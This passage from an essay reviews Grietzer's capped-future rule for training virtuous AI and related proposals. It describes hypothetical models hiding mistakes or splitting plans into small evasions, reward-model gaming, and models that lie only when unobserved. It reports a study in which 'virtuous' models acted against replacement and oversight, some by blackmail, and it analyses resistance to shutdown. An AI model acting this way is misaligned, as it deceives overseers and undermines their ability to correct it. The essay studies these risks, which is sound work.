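Both have an upper limit, and the second limit is lower. He gives no figures, but suppose the limits are 10 and 3, and the quality is honesty. A model working for a company has found a serious mistake in one of its own reports and has three options.

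| Option | Honesty now | Future honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report everything | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Hide the mistake, to keep a post in which it expects to write many honest reports | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Report the mistake but leave a minor detail vague, to save time for setting up checks on its later reports | 8.5 | 3 | 11.5 |

The model chooses the third option, which gives up half a point of honesty now for two points later. Without the cap, it would probably hide the mistake. If the post lasted for 1,000 reports and each added just a tenth of a point, future honesty would be worth 100 points, more than the model could lose by any single lie. With the cap, future honesty can't make up for losing more than 3 points today. Grietzer also suggests that a richer version could include a third term for everyone else's future acts.

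Serious wrongs still have to score low enough on the scale. A slightly misleading report that scored 7.5 now and 3 later would total 10.5 and beat the full report. Grietzer accepts mild sacrifices of this kind, so whoever sets the scale decides which lies are mild. A model might also get a bad plan past the cap by dividing it into twenty small evasions that each lose one point. Grietzer allows the rating to apply to any computation, so a developer could score the whole plan as well as its steps, but would first have to recognize the evasions as a plan.

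Grietzer's rule seems to let a system take account of results without making them its only objective. Commenters debated this balance in response to *Aligning to Virtues* (2026), which makes a related proposal to train AI systems in virtues such as integrity and kindness. One asks whether anyone would want an honest and fair AI that didn't think hard about consequences to run the Federal Aviation Administration, where what matters is whether planes crash. Another replies that an AI whose only objective was to prevent crashes would destroy all the planes. Under Grietzer's rule, the cap applies to the quality of the system's own later acts, so a decision about air traffic can score highly now partly because it takes good account of where the planes are heading. But this relies on the reward model to assess the consequences when it scores the act.

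### Four conditions for training

In an appendix, Grietzer sketches how reinforcement learning could use the rule. A reward model, most likely a language model, would rate each action for the chosen quality, and the total reward would level off as good actions accumulated. He thinks this can work only for qualities that meet four conditions.

One requirement is that rewarding good acts makes them more likely in situations the model has never met. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports encouraging evidence from the Anthropic Fellows Program, where researchers trained a language model on texts explaining its intended values before teaching it specific behaviors. The model then followed those values significantly better, even in unfamiliar situations. That result concerns explanations more than rewards. The effects of rewards can also generalize,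 though not always helpfully, as Anthropic's experiment with cheating on programming tasks showed.

Good actions must also bring in enough of the resources that further good actions require. Grietzer imagines someone who wants to be a great actor. She could first become President of the United States, so that every director would want to meet her. Or she could start in a regional theater, act well, and attract better directors, who would improve her skill and reputation. Skill and reputation are less useful in general than a president's power, but they are useful enough for acting to roughly make up the difference. If acting well in regional theater didn't lead to better opportunities, her wish to act well would become a reason to seek power.

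Developers will also want to reward other things, such as skill at programming. Grietzer's third condition is that a model can keep improving at these, by small steps and without limit, while also improving in the chosen quality. The most effective engineering manager may be a ruthless one, but a nice manager can keep getting better at managing without becoming less nice. The condition doesn't require the nice manager to ever catch up with the ruthless one, which could be a problem for a company. Because users prefer flattering replies, an honest chatbot might improve every year and still trail a flattering one.

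Finally, developers must be able to build a new reward model from the trained model, one that human experts consider a better judge of the quality, and then repeat the process. This condition is closest to MacIntyre's definition of a practice, and it relies on experts who haven't undergone value capture.

### Where mathematics stops

The rule compares mathematical acts with one another, so someone has to decide which acts are mathematical. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines. For an AI system, his examples range from opening a programming tool and searching for new papers to harvesting the Earth for computing power. He argues that mathematics plausibly has natural boundaries that exclude harvesting the Earth, but he calls the questions complex and doesn't say where those boundaries are.

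Grietzer answers that work outside a practice can have its own standards. A couple's therapist has no part in the couple's relationship, yet her work makes sense only in connection with it. He calls such work a support practice, and his other examples include coaching athletes and finding resources. Each has its own ethics toward the practice it supports. A good therapist presumably helps two partners talk honestly to each other. She doesn't talk for them, and she wouldn't threaten one of them to keep the marriage together, even if the threat would work.

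Much of what AI companies sell is closer to this description than to mathematics or chess. An AI tutor, a chatbot that gives advice after a quarrel and the Habermas Machine all support other people's practices. The idea also helps explain why hours of use are a poor measure of these products, since a couple who need fewer sessions are often doing better. Grietzer thinks the theory of AI alignment should fundamentally be a theory of how to do supporting work well. But he leaves most of that theory unwritten, and the essay has no standards that a developer could use to score a tutor as a support practice.

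The standards of a practice may not protect people outside it. Grietzer imagines an AI marriage therapist on Mars that takes excellent care of one couple and strips the Earth for computing power to do it better. The standards of therapy don't obviously forbid this, so he treats kindness, honesty and respect as practices too, ones that govern how people carry out all the others. The therapist would then have to serve the couple kindly, which it couldn't do by stripping the Earth.

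MacIntyre would call these qualities virtues, since they have no field of activity of their own. Grietzer agrees that they have no such field, but he thinks they work like practices because kind acts can make both the person who does them and other people kinder. The solution relies heavily on the score for kindness, because software can't rule out every unkind act the way it can rule out every illegal move in chess.

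### Whether the quality score is another proxy

In Grietzer's scheme, the quality score comes from a reward model, which can be wrong. Suppose it overrates proofs that open with a confident summary. Training will then produce confident summaries, a familiar form of specification gaming. A proof that deserves a 4 but scores a 9 will beat one that correctly scores an 8. The cap on the future doesn't help, because the error is in the score for the present.

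Repeating the cycle might help. Experts who noticed the summaries could reject the next reward model until it stopped favoring them. If they didn't notice, the new reward model could have the same fault, since it would come from a model that had learned to exploit that fault.

Grietzer's causal condition offers another check, because bad work that merely looks good shouldn't lead to much good work later. Fads can also spread, though, as when a fashionable method attracts citations, which attract students who then use it. Grietzer concedes that there are "forms of 'anti-excellence'" with the same power to spread. But his account also requires true excellence to come with a range of simpler qualities, such as strong theorems and clear exposition, and few fads would score well on all of them. The check is therefore worth having, provided that someone other than the original reward model judges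 the later work.

Mizumoto, Udengaard, Karekar and colleagues have also answered the objection about proxies at length. *AI safety requires a shift to character-based, virtue-centered alignment* proposes training a model with a single score for virtue, based on people's judgments of what an ideally virtuous person would do. Their next post, *iVAIS Outer and Inner Alignment*, compares the score to the praise and criticism that children receive. A parent can praise a child for admitting to breaking a window without defining honesty as whatever earns praise. The child already has a rough idea of honesty, so the praise only has to refine it in the right direction. Mizumoto and colleagues think language models already have rough ideas of the virtues too.

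Mizumoto and colleagues are right that a signal can be useful without defining its target. But a score that tracks its target over a range of ordinary cases is almost exactly what Laidlaw and colleagues mean by a proxy. Training raises the score, whatever the designers intend it to measure. Mizumoto and colleagues add that a model that acts well only to be rewarded has a defective character, and so hasn't come close to the target. That may be true of virtue as a concept, but the defect doesn't lower the model's score.

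Their stronger argument is that pretending to be virtuous takes more work than being virtuous. A model that pretends has to work out what a virtuous person would do, and also when it can safely do something else, which gets harder as the situations multiply. To add to the difficulty, they would use pairs of scenarios that differ in one respect, such as whether anyone would detect a lie. If a model lies only when nobody would know, its honesty depends on the risk of being caught. They would reward changes in what the model does, not its statements about its own motives.

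This looks like a good test of pretense, though Mizumoto and colleagues concede that a highly intelligent system might be able to predict the tests. A model could also pass the test while being consistently wrong. If it has learned to do whatever the reward model scores highly, it will behave the same way in both scenarios without having to maintain a second system.

People who sincerely care about virtue also make mistakes of this sort. A commenter on *Aligning to Virtues* points out that virtue ethics does not avoid Goodhart's law, citing flagellants, extreme ascetics and courage that turned into recklessness. The commenter also worries that virtues are easy to reinterpret. For example, someone can decide that an opponent has broken his word and that justice now calls for attacking him. Grietzer's cap stops a system from trading away much present justice for a better future, but it can't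 stop a system from describing an attack as just and scoring it at 9.

### Standards from outside

A reader's comment on the essay at The Gradient asks what it would mean "for a machine to machine machinically." If a machine's nature is to optimize, the reader argues, Grietzer's formula amounts only to optimizing optimization optimally, which is empty. If machines have other excellences, Grietzer hasn't said what they are or why they would agree with human virtues. The reader also accuses him of treating machines as the dishonest scientists he describes treat science, by overriding an activity's own methods with an outside theory of what is best.

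The accusation is the weaker part of the comment, at least for designers. Human newcomers to a practice also start by accepting standards set by others. A model that writes proofs contributes to the mathematicians' practice, so their standards are the relevant ones. The reader comes close to this view and regards human virtues as the best available stand-in.

The point about a machine's nature has more force, because Grietzer claims that the way of acting he describes is natural for AI systems as well as for people. By "natural" he means, among other things, stable and easy to learn. He argues that training and natural selection both strengthen whatever succeeds. If honest acts succeed and make further honest acts easier, each success strengthens the habit. A system with a distant goal risks being taken over by its own methods. Grietzer compares such a system to a democratic government that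 sets up a secret police to hunt down democracy's enemies and raises its budget whenever the police convincingly report finding one. After some years, the police may have more influence on the government than the voters do.

This is a good reason to expect a self-strengthening habit to last, but a weaker reason to expect the habit to be honesty, since flattery that wins approval also strengthens itself. Which habit spreads depends on what developers and users reward.

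### What researchers have tested

Grietzer has posted no experimental results so far. Manifund, a website for funding projects, records two donations of $10,000 to test the idea. Grietzer's plan on the project's page, *Virtue-Ethical Rationality and Training Dynamics*, was to spend three to four months working out the claims, gathering initial evidence and turning the claims into guidelines for training language models. In his latest updates there, he reports only that experimental work with Joel Lehman is in progress. Gavin Leech, explaining on the same page why he wanted to fund the project, calls it an open question whether anyone can instill stable loops of this kind in current models.

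There is also little related work. Mizumoto and colleagues mention only preliminary studies of human intuitions, in which judgments about virtuous character were more stable than judgments about whether an act was right. AI companies train their models to have particular traits and values, but the RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* describes this training as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

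The nearest experiment is by Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*. They wrote three sets of principles for a model to follow. A "virtuous" set, based on modern followers of Aristotle, called for excellence, honesty, justice, autonomy and a sense of self-worth. A "subordinate" set, based on Aristotle's account of natural slaves, called for obedience to humans. A third, general set called for the model to be helpful and harmless. For each set, they had a language model criticize and rewrite answers to difficult requests according to the principles, then trained other models to imitate the rewritten answers.

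When asked for help with things like weapons, harassment and cybercrime, the virtuous models were about as safe as the general ones and safer than the subordinate ones. But across 779 statements about power and independence, including acquiring influence and escaping human monitoring, the virtuous models gave worrying answers most often and the subordinate models least often. The researchers also placed larger models in 240 simulated workplaces, where the model read in staff emails that its organization planned, for example, to replace it or require approval for its actions. The virtuous models acted against such decisions more often than the subordinate ones.

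These results are a warning to anyone who assumes that a virtuous AI will accept correction, but they are weaker evidence about Grietzer's proposal. Del Pinal and colleagues asked for autonomy and self-worth, so some resistance isn't surprising. Their measure of resistance also counted asking managers to reconsider as well as blackmailing them. Their models learned by imitation, without a reward for the quality of each act or a cap on the value of the future.

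Grietzer would also treat willingness to accept correction as a practice of its own. A system that tried to maximize its future willingness might fight anyone who wanted to change it, whereas one that pursued the same aim cooperatively would not. His rule still leaves some room for resistance. With a cap of 3, a system that expects a shutdown to end all its later good acts can lose up to 3 points by complying, so it will comply only if the reward model scores compliance above resistance by more than that loss.
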